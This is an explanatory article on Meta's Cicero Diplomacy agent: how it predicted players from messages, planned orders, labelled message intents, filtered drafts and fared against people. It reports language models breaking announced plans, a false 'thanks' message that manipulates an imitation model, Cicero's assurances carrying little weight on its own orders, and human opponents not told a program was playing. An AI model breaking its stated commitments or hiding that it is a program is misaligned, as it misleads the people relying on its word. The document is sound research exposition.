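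The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so a sender's record in one setting may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Some models also treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, which put some at a disadvantage from the first round. People playing Diplomacy need not settle on a plan before they write, so they may change their minds more often.

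Another approach is to predict the action directly, using the message as one piece of evidence. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) tested eight language models this way, using data from 42 people who each played a repeated game similar to the prisoner's dilemma against AI agents and could talk to the agent before every decision. Given only past decisions, the models could compare a case of cooperation with a case of defection and correctly rate the first as more likely to be cooperation about 80 per cent of the time. Adding the conversation did not detectably improve their predictions.

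| What the player did | Correct predictions from past decisions alone | Correct predictions with the conversation added |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their word | 76% | 95% |
| Broke their word | 65% | 17% |
| All rounds in which the player stated a plan | 73% | 74% |

When given the conversation, the models mostly predicted that people would do what they said. Judging from the figures, people kept their word about 73 per cent of the time, so the accuracy gained when they kept it and the accuracy lost when they broke it almost cancelled out. In a game with fewer broken promises, these predictions would be more accurate overall, but they would still fail when someone broke a promise, which is when a player most needs a warning.

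A prediction can also be based partly on whether the speaker has a reason to act as promised. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) describes such a method for finding alliances in human Diplomacy games. A language model extracts the agreements from the conversation, and parts of Cicero predict each player's intentions before and after the negotiation and the value of their options. The method then scores whether each player could reasonably choose to honour the agreement. These scores predicted alliances significantly better than methods based on approximate equilibria, which assume that everyone plays strategically but leave out what each player has come to believe about the others. Cicero itself predicted orders from the conversation and the board together, without labelling messages as true or false.

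## How did Cicero use conversation to predict and plan?

Cicero's planning module uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player will do, and chooses orders for Cicero's own units. A language model trained on human Diplomacy messages writes messages that fit the plan. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position. Cicero plans again each time it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest orders when the negotiation ends.

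### A first prediction from the conversation

Cicero's planning starts with a model that imitates people. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) took a language model that could already predict Diplomacy messages and trained it further to predict orders (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The model receives text containing one player's conversations, the board position, recent orders and details such as the player's rating. It predicts orders for all seven players, but the only messages it uses are those that this one player could have read.

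If Italy promises Austria support into Bohemia, the model assigns a higher probability to that support order. It learned this from how people acted after similar conversations in recorded games, not from rules about promises. Some of those people were lying, so its predictions already allow for a typical amount of lying.

### Why imitation was not enough

False messages can easily skew the imitation model's predictions. In one position, it gave a probability of about 94 per cent to England convoying an army to Norway, the natural continuation of England's opening. Russia wanted the army to go to Belgium instead and wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model then gave Belgium a probability of 85 per cent.

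Brown and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that the thanks and the convoy go together, but not why. In human games, people usually thank each other for an agreement only when they have made one, and the agreement leads to both the thanks and the convoy. A program that followed the model's predictions would let Russia choose England's orders by thanking England for them. In a similar example from Meta AI (2022), a player says they are glad that the program agreed to move its unit out of Paris. The program might then leave Paris even if this was a clear blunder.

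Cicero also scored higher against programs that only imitated people when it sent more messages. In simulated games against six of these programs, one copy of Cicero scored 32.0 per cent normally and 50.4 per cent with a setting that made it send about four times as many messages. The programs had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so more messages made them more cooperative. Against six copies of Cicero, the same setting raised the score only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

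### Combining words with interests

Cicero therefore uses the imitation model's predictions as the anchor policy for piKL, which adjusts them according to what each player could gain. In the earlier example, Italy could gain 0.10 of the final score by breaking its deal with Austria and attacking it. With λ at 0.1, piKL raised the predicted chance of the attack from 20 to 40 per cent.

Now suppose Italy writes that it no longer trusts Austria. The imitation model reverses its prediction and gives an attack an 80 per cent probability. The odds of an attack become (0.8/0.2) × exp(0.10/0.1), or about 10.9 to 1, a 92 per cent chance. The table shows how the prediction changes with the message and Italy's interests.

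| Italy's message | Chance of attack from imitation alone | If attacking costs Italy 0.10 | If it gains Italy 0.10 | If it gains Italy 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 20% | 8% | 40% | 83% |
| Hostile | 80% | 60% | 92% | 99% |

When Italy has a lot to gain, Cicero expects an attack even after a friendly message. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that it never explicitly predicts whether a message is deceptive. It predicts Italy's orders directly instead, since even a perfect lie detector would not reveal a later change of plan. (The researchers did use a rough lie score to prepare training data for the dialogue model.)

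This approach works best when a lie concerns the sender's own moves and the sender would gain from breaking its word. If Italy lies about what Turkey said, Italy's payoffs may not reveal the lie.

Like Diplodocus, Cicero varies λ during planning, drawing from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. If attacking gains Italy 0.10, averaging over the six values gives a 76 per cent chance of attack after the friendly message and 96 per cent after the hostile one. The researchers chose a wide range so that Cicero's plans would work both against people who act as their messages suggest and against people who readily go back on them.

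Two adjustments make the predictions more cautious. The researchers noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in value when the position is volatile, so Cicero raises every λ when its estimates of the final score vary widely over the next few moves. If the standard deviation of these estimates is 0.10 instead of the 0.05 typical at the start of a game, λ roughly doubles. Cicero also multiplies λ by ten on the first turn to allow for the variety of openings people play.

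The method assumes that people partly follow habit and partly calculate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found some support for this in chess. Imitation alone correctly predicted 53.2 per cent of the moves of players rated between 1900 and 1999, and adding a search for good moves raised this to 54.3 per cent. The improvement was smaller for weaker players, who probably plan less. But chess players do not negotiate, so this result does not show how well the method interprets messages.

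### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues use an example to show the effect of conversation. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping. Cicero proposes that they stop so that England can concentrate on Russia while France concentrates on Italy. The researchers then compare three possible replies from England, keeping the board position the same.

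| England's reply | What Cicero predicts or concludes | What Cicero plans |
|---|---|---|
| It will leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw to the North Sea, with a probability of 85% | Withdraw the fleet as agreed and start moving armies away from the coast |
| France has fought it all game and might stab it, so it cannot agree | England will attack, with a probability of about 90% | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
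| It will leave the Channel if France moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make France too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

The first two replies lead to opposite plans because they change the anchor policy for England. The third also sounds friendly, and a program that only imitated people might have accepted it. Cicero instead compares the values of the possible orders and rejects the proposed army moves as too dangerous. It still follows part of the offer by withdrawing its fleet.

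The researchers chose this example to illustrate the method. It does not show how often Cicero's predictions were right in real games.

### Planning around private conversations

Diplodocus could plan for all seven players at once because everyone in a no-press game sees the same information. In full press, planning this way would give the simulated players knowledge that the real ones lack. Suppose Cicero plays England and has privately agreed with France to attack Denmark. If Cicero planned for everyone at once, the simulated Germany would adjust to the attack and send its army in Kiel to support Denmark. The real Germany has not seen the agreement and may guard Holland instead.

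Cicero therefore plans separately with each of the other six players. To predict Germany, it uses only the conversation between England and Germany. The imitation model predicts orders for both of them from that conversation, so the simulated Germany responds to what England's messages to Germany suggest. Planning then repeats these steps 256 times:

1. Cicero draws a value of λ and a set of orders for England and for Germany.
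2. It draws orders for the other five players from a faster model that does not read messages but takes the English and German orders into account.
3. It works out the position after the turn and uses the value function to estimate how well England and Germany would do from there.
4. It updates both players' policies with the results.

To save time, Cicero evaluates only 35 possible sets of orders for each player. It samples 30 from the imitation model and takes another 30 from the faster model, which may produce strong moves that people seldom make. It then keeps the 35 to which the imitation model assigns the highest probability. Cicero can therefore discard a strong but very unusual move before estimating its value.

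Keeping conversations separate also has a drawback. Suppose Cicero is playing England, and France warns it that Germany is about to attack. As the researchers describe the method, the warning would change Cicero's prediction for France but not directly its prediction for Germany, because the warning is part of the conversation with France. A human player would probably consider it when judging Germany too.

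### Allowing for deals Cicero cannot see

Planning produces a separate prediction for each of the six other players. If Cicero treated these predictions as independent, it would underestimate the danger of secret agreements, such as the coin toss between England and France. Brown and colleagues give the example of Germany promising to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero does not know which province they have chosen, but it should expect the French move and the German support to match.

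Cicero corrects for this in three steps. It first draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the six separate predictions. It then gives each combination *a* a weight of

*w*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) / [*P*(*a*₁) × *P*(*a*₂) × … × *P*(*a*₆)].

Here *P*(*a*) is the faster model's probability for the whole combination, and *P*(*a*₁) to *P*(*a*₆) are its probabilities for each player's part separately. A weight above 1 means the orders occur together more often than they would by chance. Cicero then uses the weighted combinations as its joint prediction.

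Suppose Cicero plays Germany, and England and France may attack Denmark or Holland together. From their messages, Cicero estimates an 80 per cent chance that England will attack Denmark and a 50 per cent chance that France will support an attack there. The faster model, which does not use the messages, gives each player an equal chance of choosing either province but a 90 per cent chance that their choices match. It therefore gives each matching pair 45 per cent and each mismatched pair 5 per cent. If the choices were independent, every pair would have 25 per cent, so the weights are 45/25 = 1.8 for matching pairs and 5/25 = 0.2 for mismatched pairs.

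| England attacks | France supports an attack on | Chance if independent | Weight | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Denmark | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
| Denmark | Holland | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Holland | Denmark | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Holland | Holland | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

If the army in Kiel does not help defend either province, the chance that Germany loses one rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The correction also raises the chance that France supports an attack on Denmark from 50 to 74 per cent, because England will probably attack there and the two have likely agreed on a target.

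Cicero does not learn what England and France have written to each other. It accounts only for how often players in similar positions coordinate, so it will expect a deal even between two players who are not speaking. The weights also cannot restore a combination missing from the 1,000 samples.

### Choosing the orders

Cicero then chooses the orders with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*).

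Here *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected score from its own orders *a*, given the joint prediction for the other players, and τ(*a*) is the probability the imitation model assigns to those orders given the conversation. Cicero therefore plays a best response with a small bonus for acting as a person would after the same conversation. It sets λ to 0.003 when choosing its own orders, much lower than most of the values it uses to predict other players.

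This small λ greatly weakens Russia's trick. Suppose that after the false thanks, the imitation model gives 85 per cent to one set of orders for Belgium and 15 per cent to one set for Norway. The bonus for Belgium is larger by 0.003 × log(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005. Cicero would still choose Norway if it were worth more than Belgium by over about half a percentage point of the final score. The trick could work only when the two choices were almost equally good, and then Cicero would lose very little.

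The same small λ means that Cicero's own assurances have little influence on its orders. An assurance makes the promised orders more likely under the imitation model, but Cicero can still choose different orders if they are slightly better.

Cicero had to do all this within five-minute negotiations. It used a separate machine for each of its six conversations and another to keep its orders up to date. Planning and writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, and a machine restarted only if a new message came from the player it was writing to. So Cicero could send England a message that did not reflect what France had just said.

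### Learning from games without conversation

The researchers had only about 100,000 final results from human games to train the value function, and a single result is weak evidence about a position many turns earlier. Self-play could produce many more games, but simulating every conversation would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by using players' orders as evidence of conversation. When England attacks Denmark and France supports that attack, the two have probably talked. The researchers trained a model to predict the orders of all seven players together from the board and recent orders, without any messages. The model still learns which orders tend to go together in games where people can talk.

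This model became the anchor policy for self-play. Ordinary piKL gives each player a separate anchor, but here all seven share one. If *a* is now a set of orders for all seven players, its probability is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp[(*Q*₁(*a*₁) + … + *Q*₇(*a*₇))/λ],

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the expected value to player *i* of its own part. In the example of Denmark and Holland, suppose neither target is better than the other for anyone. With separate anchors that give each province 50 per cent, England and France would choose the same target only half the time. With a shared anchor, they would do so 90 per cent of the time, as people who could talk might. Self-play can then teach the value function how dangerous Germany's position is.

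The full calculation is impossible because 35 choices for each of seven players give about 64 billion combinations. The researchers approximated it by drawing each player's orders separately and reweighting the combinations, much as Cicero does during a game. They trained the policy and the value function on the results and repeated the process over many games. The anchor stayed fixed, as with Diplodocus.

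Brown and colleagues tested four value functions by giving each to a program that played against other programs. The scores are percentages, with standard errors of about 1 point.

| How the value function learned | Score against six imitators that coordinated their orders | Score among programs that planned independently |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with players treated separately | 45 | 17 |
| Imitation, with players treated jointly | 46 | 15 |
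| Self-play, with players treated separately (the method of Diplodocus) | 47 | 26 |
| Self-play, with players treated jointly (the method of Cicero) | 55 | 22 |

Cicero's method did best against opponents who coordinated, but did worse than Diplodocus's method against opponents who did not. This would be expected if the value function had learned to anticipate coordination. The training also improved the complete system, which scored 32.0 per cent against six imitators that could exchange messages, compared with 25.8 per cent when the value function was trained only on human games.

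Another test gives a rough idea of how much coordination itself helps. Six imitators played against one program that planned ahead. Together they scored 47 per cent when their orders were predicted separately and 52 per cent when their orders were predicted jointly. They sent no messages in either case, so the gain came from orders that fitted together better. All the players were programs, and people who can talk may coordinate better or worse than the joint model.

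### What the plan leaves out

The value function does not take messages as input, so Cicero models the effect of conversation only on the current turn's orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero does not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

Suppose Cicero plays Austria, and Italy warns that it will spend the rest of the game helping Turkey if Austria betrays it. The warning can change Cicero's prediction of Italy's orders this turn. But when Cicero estimates the value of a betrayal, the value function's only inputs are the position and the orders that led to it. The estimate may account for some hostility because Austria has just attacked Italy, but no more than if Italy had made no threat. On the next turn, the imitation model takes Italy's angry messages as input, and Cicero adjusts its predictions. Cicero can therefore react to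 a damaged relationship, but it cannot account for the specific threat of later retaliation before it attacks.

Promises of later help raise the same problem. If Italy offers support next year in return for support now, Cicero can estimate what it would lose by helping this turn, but its value function does not account for the favour Italy would owe. The function assigns the same value to two identical positions with the same recent orders, even if Italy is grateful in one and planning revenge in the other.

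The limitation stated in the research paper is a better guide to what Cicero could plan than Meta AI's more generous description. Meta AI says Cicero can work out that it will need a certain player's support later in the game and then plan how to win that player's favour. The dialogue model can write about later turns because people do so in the games it learned from. In one test game, Cicero and Italy discussed a long-term campaign against Turkey, but the planning module did not calculate how such a conversation would affect Italy's goodwill.

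This limitation may help explain why Wongkamjan and colleagues found Cicero's communication more transactional than that of top human players, who rely more on building alliances. It also meant that Cicero's planning module could not weigh what a lie would gain on the current turn against the loss of trust, which is an important reason for honesty. Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, points out in *AI Finds A Way* that each lie makes the other player less likely to believe the next message.

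## How did Cicero write messages that fit its plans?

Cicero's planning module produced orders, and a separate dialogue model wrote the messages. The researchers connected the two by giving the dialogue model an *intent* for each message, which is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. In an example from Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the program plays France, and the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy. The dialogue model might then greet England and ask for that support.

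### Imitating human messages

The dialogue model began as R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on internet text. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it further on the 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. It learned to predict a player's next message from what that player could see, including the board, recent orders and conversations with all six other players. The input also included the player's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, the researchers always set this to 5, roughly the top fifth of players, so that the model would imitate strong players.

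A model trained only in this way writes what a person in the same position might write. Suppose Cicero plays Austria and plans to enter Bohemia with Italian support. If most people in Austria's position would offer Italy a truce, the model will probably offer one too. The offer may sound natural, but it won't get Italy's support for the move. The model might even promise to stay out of Bohemia. With intents, the planning module determines what to ask for, and the dialogue model only has to write the message.

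For the first message of a game, the model had no earlier messages whose style it could follow, so the researchers added two messages by expert players to its input as examples. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, reviewers preferred the version written with these examples 73 per cent of the time.

### How do you label a message with its intent?

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders its sender and recipient would most likely give if neither received any further messages. These orders cover the current turn and later phases, up to the next turn on which units move. Training the dialogue model required millions of messages paired with intents, but the recorded games contained only messages and orders.

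The orders that players eventually gave make poor labels for their earlier messages. In one example, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France answers that this army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. The final orders are for an attack on Holland, although England's first message was about defending Belgium. Lies cause a similar problem. If Italy promises Austria support and then attacks Vienna, the promise is labeled with an attack. A model trained on such pairs would learn to promise support when it planned to attack.

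The researchers therefore trained another model to infer each message's intent from the conversation:

1. They removed the turns in which a player had probably lied.
2. They trained the model on the remaining turns to predict orders from conversations.
3. For each message they wanted to label, they gave the model the conversation only up to that message, so later changes of plan could not affect the label.
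4. They added an invented message from each of the two players, "I've entered those orders", so the model would treat the proposal as accepted.
5. They used the orders the model predicted as the label.

When predicting the recipient's orders, the model received only the conversation between the two players. This made it more likely to predict that the recipient would go along with the sender.

The players had not marked their lies, so Brown and colleagues looked for turns that seemed likely to provoke a complaint. An earlier dialogue model estimated how likely each player was to begin the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The lie score of a turn was

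*L* = max over *i*, *j* of Σ *P*(player *i* sends *m* to player *j*),

where the sum covers a list of complaints *m*. The researchers removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores. An honest player who changed plans might provoke the same complaint, but removing that turn does no harm, because its final orders would not match the messages either.

To test the labels, the researchers manually labelled 194 messages with the orders they referred to. For example, they labelled a request to move from Munich to Burgundy with that move. Each row of the table adds one improvement to the row above.

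| Labelling method | Labels that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Adding the invented agreement | 93% |
| Removing turns with high lie scores | 97% |

The last improvement amounts to about eight of the 194 messages. The test also counted a label as correct if it contained the orders in the message, even if it included other orders.

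### Choosing an intent during play

During a game, the planning module supplied the intents. Cicero's part of each intent was the orders it currently planned to give. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this rule to make Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible, though a later section examines how honest it was in practice. However, the rule could lead Cicero to reveal an attack to its victim. It also left the dialogue model with few good examples to follow when a plan was hostile, because people seldom announce their attacks.

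Cicero chose the recipient's orders from those that met two conditions. The planning module had to assign them at least one tenth the probability of the most likely option, and a model of human intents had to predict that a person might discuss them at that point. Of these, Cicero chose the orders that gave it the highest expected score.

Suppose Austria is writing to Italy about the army in Tyrolia, with these invented numbers.

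| Italy's army in Tyrolia | Probability from planning | Probability that a person would discuss it | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 45% | 25% | 16% |
| Supports Austria into Bohemia | 25% | 50% | 19% |
| Moves to Vienna | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Moves to Piedmont | 3% | 22% | 20% |

The planning probability must be at least 4.5 per cent, which rules out Piedmont, and the probability of discussion must be at least 5 per cent, which rules out Vienna. Austria gains more if the Italian army supports it than if that army holds, so Cicero asks for support, even though it predicts that Italy is more likely to hold. The recipient's part of an intent is therefore a proposal, and may differ from the action Cicero predicts is most likely.

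The planning module often rated an action as likely because it would benefit the recipient, so Cicero could suggest a good move that the recipient had not thought of. To save time, Cicero predicted the later orders in an intent with its model of human intents instead of planning them, so its messages about next year usually reflected what people tend to propose.

### One position, three plans

Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model three different intents for England in the same position. It wrote these messages.

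| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and argues that France will fall | Asks how Germany will open and mentions a possible chance at Belgium |
| Convoy an army to Norway and move to the Barents Sea, against Russia | Asks about the plan for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
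| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Says that Germany will gain three units unless France blocks it | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

The messages to France change from a request for help to an offer of it. Russia, however, receives exactly the same message under the second and third plans, though only the second plan threatens Russia. That message is a question about Norway that fits both plans and leaves out the move to the Barents Sea. Messages usually agreed with the intent but did not have to mention all of it.

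### Did intents improve the messages?

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations. The table gives the share of unfiltered messages that passed each test.

| What the model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Particularly high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
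| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Information about the board did the most to prevent mistakes about the position. Adding intents did the most to keep messages consistent with the plan, raising the number of consistent messages from 105 to 117. Even the model that received only the conversation wrote messages consistent with the plan three quarters of the time, probably because many Diplomacy messages do not commit the writer to any move.

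The two experts belonged to the research team and had chosen the situations for being interesting, so messages from ordinary situations might have received different ratings. The experts did not know which model had written each message.

Intents did not improve Cicero's results in simulated games. A version without intents or filters scored 35.5 per cent against six programs that imitated people, compared with 32.0 per cent for the full version. Brown and colleagues explain that removing the filters let more messages through, and that these opponents became friendlier the more messages they received, whatever the messages said. Against six copies of Cicero, the two versions scored almost the same, 14.5 and 14.3 per cent.

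The researchers did not test a version of Cicero without intents in games against people. They said in a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, under the name MetaAI_Official, that such a version would probably frustrate people, who would then refuse to cooperate with it and soon recognize it as an AI. The direct evidence that intents improved Cicero's messages therefore comes mainly from the experts' ratings.

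### Filtering out nonsense

Even when given an intent, the dialogue model sometimes discussed impossible moves or contradicted itself. Cicero could lose an ally by sending a nonsensical message. Such a message could also lead to more nonsense, because the model tended to imitate its own earlier messages. Cicero therefore checked each draft before sending it.

Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from faulty ones, which they produced in several ways:

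- They replaced names, for example changing "Paris" to "Picardy".
- They removed up to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that the reply no longer followed from it.
- They hid half the words in a message and had a model fill the gaps without seeing the game.
- They had a weak model complete explanations that began with words such as "because".
- They produced messages with wrong numbers or misplaced negatives, since the dialogue model often miscounted units by one or two.

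Several classifiers each estimated the probability that a draft message was nonsense, and Cicero rejected the draft if any estimate exceeded that classifier's threshold. In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83 per cent of the nonsense.

The nonsense classifiers also rejected many sensible messages. The researchers set the thresholds using 1,448 messages, of which experts had marked 348 as nonsense. The classifiers flagged 90 per cent of the nonsense and 63 per cent of all the messages, so they must have flagged about 55 per cent of the sensible ones. Nonsense made up about 6 per cent of the messages that passed, down from 24 per cent of the full set. In Cicero's games against people, the classifiers rejected 53 per cent of drafts, so Cicero needed about two drafts on average to produce one that passed.

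A strict filter might let through only bland messages such as "ok". The researchers checked for this by comparing message lengths before and after filtering. The median length fell by 7.3 per cent overall, but by only 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters.

*AutoReply* (2022) describes a way to detect nonsensical Diplomacy messages without training a classifier. Like the lie score, the method uses the dialogue model's own predictions of what a player will write next. If "I don't understand" is a likely reply, the message is probably nonsense. Hand-written replies worked fairly well, and replies found by an automatic search worked about as well as large trained classifiers.

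Simpler rules rejected about 15 per cent of a sample of 1,330 drafts from Cicero's games against people, mostly for being too short. Cicero could not open a conversation with a message of under 20 characters or send two such messages in a row, because one dull message tended to lead to another. It also could not repeat a message word for word within a turn. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tended to invent facts about them. To catch insults, they added phrases found in Diplomacy messages to an existing list of offensive words. Standard classifiers for offensive language would not have worked, because messages such as "Let's attack France" are normal in the game.

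### Does the message contradict the plan?

Another filter checked whether a draft made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A model that predicts orders from conversations estimated the probability of these orders with and without the draft. Cicero rejected the draft *m* if

*P*(planned orders | conversation and *m*) − *P*(planned orders | conversation)

was below −0.005. Suppose Austria plans to enter Bohemia, and the model gives this a 60 per cent probability. If a draft saying that the army will stay in Vienna lowers the probability to 30 per cent, Cicero discards it.

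The researchers tested this filter on 1,013 messages, of which only 20 contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65 per cent) but also removed about 240 of the others (24 per cent), so only about one rejected message in twenty was a real contradiction. The 65 per cent estimate is uncertain because it depends on so few cases, and the researchers used the same messages to set the threshold.

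A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found that only a minority of the messages this filter rejected were clear contradictions. Many of the rejected messages were poorly written or "generic waffle", and the expert thought the conversation was better without them. In the games against people, the filter rejected 19 per cent of drafts.

### Does the message give too much away?

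A message can match Cicero's plan and still harm it. Suppose Cicero plays England in the earlier example and plans to attack Denmark with French support. The attack has a 50 per cent chance of success if Germany has to guess whether to protect Denmark or Holland. If mentioning Denmark makes Germany 90 per cent likely to protect it, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

The value filter looked for such mistakes in four steps:

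1. The dialogue model wrote eight drafts.
2. For each draft, piKL predicted what the recipient would do after reading it.
3. Cicero estimated how well its planned orders would do against that response.
4. If the best and worst estimates differed by at least 0.7 percentage points of the final score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero removed the three worst drafts and chose one of the others at random.

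If capturing Denmark adds 4 points to England's expected score, the attack is worth 2 points when Germany is guessing and 0.4 after the leak. That 1.6-point drop is large enough for the filter to act. Brown and colleagues set the limits so that it would do so about 15 per cent of the time.

Because the filter used piKL, it assigned little value to drafts that made absurd requests. If a draft asked Germany to abandon Berlin, for example, piKL would predict that Germany would refuse.

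Experts compared messages the filter accepted with ones it rejected in 127 situations. When they preferred one of the two, they chose the accepted message 62 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. The improvement was modest partly because the filter removed the worst drafts but did not look for the most persuasive one, as the researchers did not want to restrict Cicero's conversation too much. Cicero tried to influence other players mainly through the orders it proposed, and much less through how it argued for them.

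The filters also missed some mistakes. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. Cicero suggested that Italy move an army to Venice, then said it was "not a fan" of the move.

### When to write, and to whom

Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 games against people, or about 132 per game. It would miss chances to find allies if it wrote too little, but writing too much could lead it into conversations unlike those it had learned from or reveal that it was a program.

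The researchers trained a model on human games to predict whether a player would write to each of the others and how long the player would wait before doing so. But the recorded games did not show when each turn began or ended, so the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or even after it. The researchers therefore used only its prediction of whether to write. Cicero sent a message after 15 seconds, or as soon as it had finished planning and writing if that took longer. It stayed silent only if the predicted probability of silence was at least 75 per cent. This rule agreed with human judgements in 92 per cent of 59 test situations.

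The top 5 per cent of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average, so imitating the average player would have made Cicero send too few. The model that scheduled messages also had no access to Cicero's plans, so it could miss the need to arrange a joint attack. The researchers therefore added two rules. In the first two years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player it initially planned to cooperate with, for example where one would support the other or both would attack the same power.

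The rule about cooperation applied to at least one player on 65.5 per cent of turns after the first two years. It accounted for less than about 16 per cent of the messages on those turns, because most of Cicero's messages came from conversations already under way or started by the scheduling model.

### What intents could not express

An intent contained only orders for two players, so it could represent a request for support into Bohemia, but not the purpose of a question, the reason for a move or the decision to reveal a secret. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's control over all three.

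The dialogue model could still ask questions and give reasons because it had learned this from people. In the example with three plans, England asks France about Belgium, but the planning module did not decide that England needed this information or work out which question was most likely to get it. Similarly, Cicero could tell France that Germany had suggested attacking France, but no intent could instruct the dialogue model to do so. The value filter might reject a harmful disclosure, but only after the model had written it.

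The researchers considered intents that would include other players' actions, focus on particular orders or set a message's tone. They rejected these because such intents would be harder to label in human messages and harder for the planning module to choose. The dialogue model might also handle unusual combinations poorly.

Cicero also had difficulty with long-term alliances. In a game recorded by Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero, playing Turkey, tells Italy that theirs is the strongest alliance in the game and asks to work together. Italy, a human player, agrees on condition that Turkey does not build too many fleets. An intent could include Turkey's orders up to the next turn on which units move, but not a limit on its fleets for the rest of the game. Cicero could also fail to take the agreement into account later, because the dialogue model and the model that predicted orders from conversations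 usually had access to only the last few turns of messages.

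## Did talking win Cicero its games?

Cicero scored nearly twice an even share in an online league against people, using planning and dialogue together. To measure what the dialogue added, researchers would have to compare Cicero with a version that planned the same way but could not talk, and they have tried such versions only in simulated games. A later study measured how often Cicero's messages changed people's plans and concluded that Cicero won through tactics.

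### The 2022 league

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in a league on webDiplomacy from 19 August to 13 October 2022. It played 40 games, each against six people from a pool of 82, and sent 5,277 messages. Each negotiation lasted five minutes so a game could finish within two hours.

A player who reached 18 centres scored 100 per cent and everyone else scored nothing. If nobody did, the players split the score at the end of 1908 by the sum-of-squares rule. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent, compared with an even share of 14.3 per cent. Its six opponents split the remaining 74.2 per cent, an average of 12.4 per cent each.

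| Participants compared | Cicero's rank |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the 40 games | 10th of 83 |
| Those who played more than one game | 4th of 46 (top 10 per cent) |
| Those who played at least five games | 2nd of 19 |
| Those in an eight-game tournament within the league | 1st of 21 |

Six of the nine people ranked above Cicero played only once. The one regular player ahead of it averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. The tournament ranked participants by their best three games out of a maximum of six, which favoured those who played often. Only six participants played five or more games.

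Cicero's average score comes from 40 games, so its margin of error is wide. Diplodocus's average over 50 games had a standard error of 4 points. If Cicero's results varied as much from game to game, its standard error would be about 4.5 points. Cicero was very probably better than the average participant, but the field was uneven, with half of its opponents averaging less than 7 per cent.

The league's conditions may also have made weaknesses in Cicero's conversation harder to see. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that a program was in their game. Bakhtin and colleagues expected people to treat a known program differently, because in their earlier no-press experiments some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. No in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed Cicero was a program, though one player voiced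 a suspicion after a game. The researchers suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed partly because players were under time pressure and people make similar mistakes. They expect slower games, in which people negotiate in more detail, to be harder for Cicero.

The blogger Zvi argued that the fixed end date favoured Cicero, because an approaching end changes how people should play the earlier turns. One of Cicero's developers replied in the comments that a later end would have suited Cicero better because it handled endgames well. They also disagreed about Cicero's tactics. Zvi called them mediocre, judging from a sample game. The developer, who had come third in that year's North American championship, said that experts generally found the tactics extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in the dialogue.

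Diplodocus had averaged 27 per cent against people without sending messages, but the other players in those games couldn't send them either. In full press, the other six players may agree to attack whoever stays silent.

### Orders before and after a negotiation

Bakhtin and colleagues also compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They ran Diplodocus-High on the same positions and checked each set of orders against what the other players did. The table gives averages per game. The last two columns show the number of supports the player gave or received.

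| Source of the orders | Supports given to other powers | Decisive supports | Supports for a move that the other player made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before the negotiation | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Cicero, after the negotiation | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| The human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

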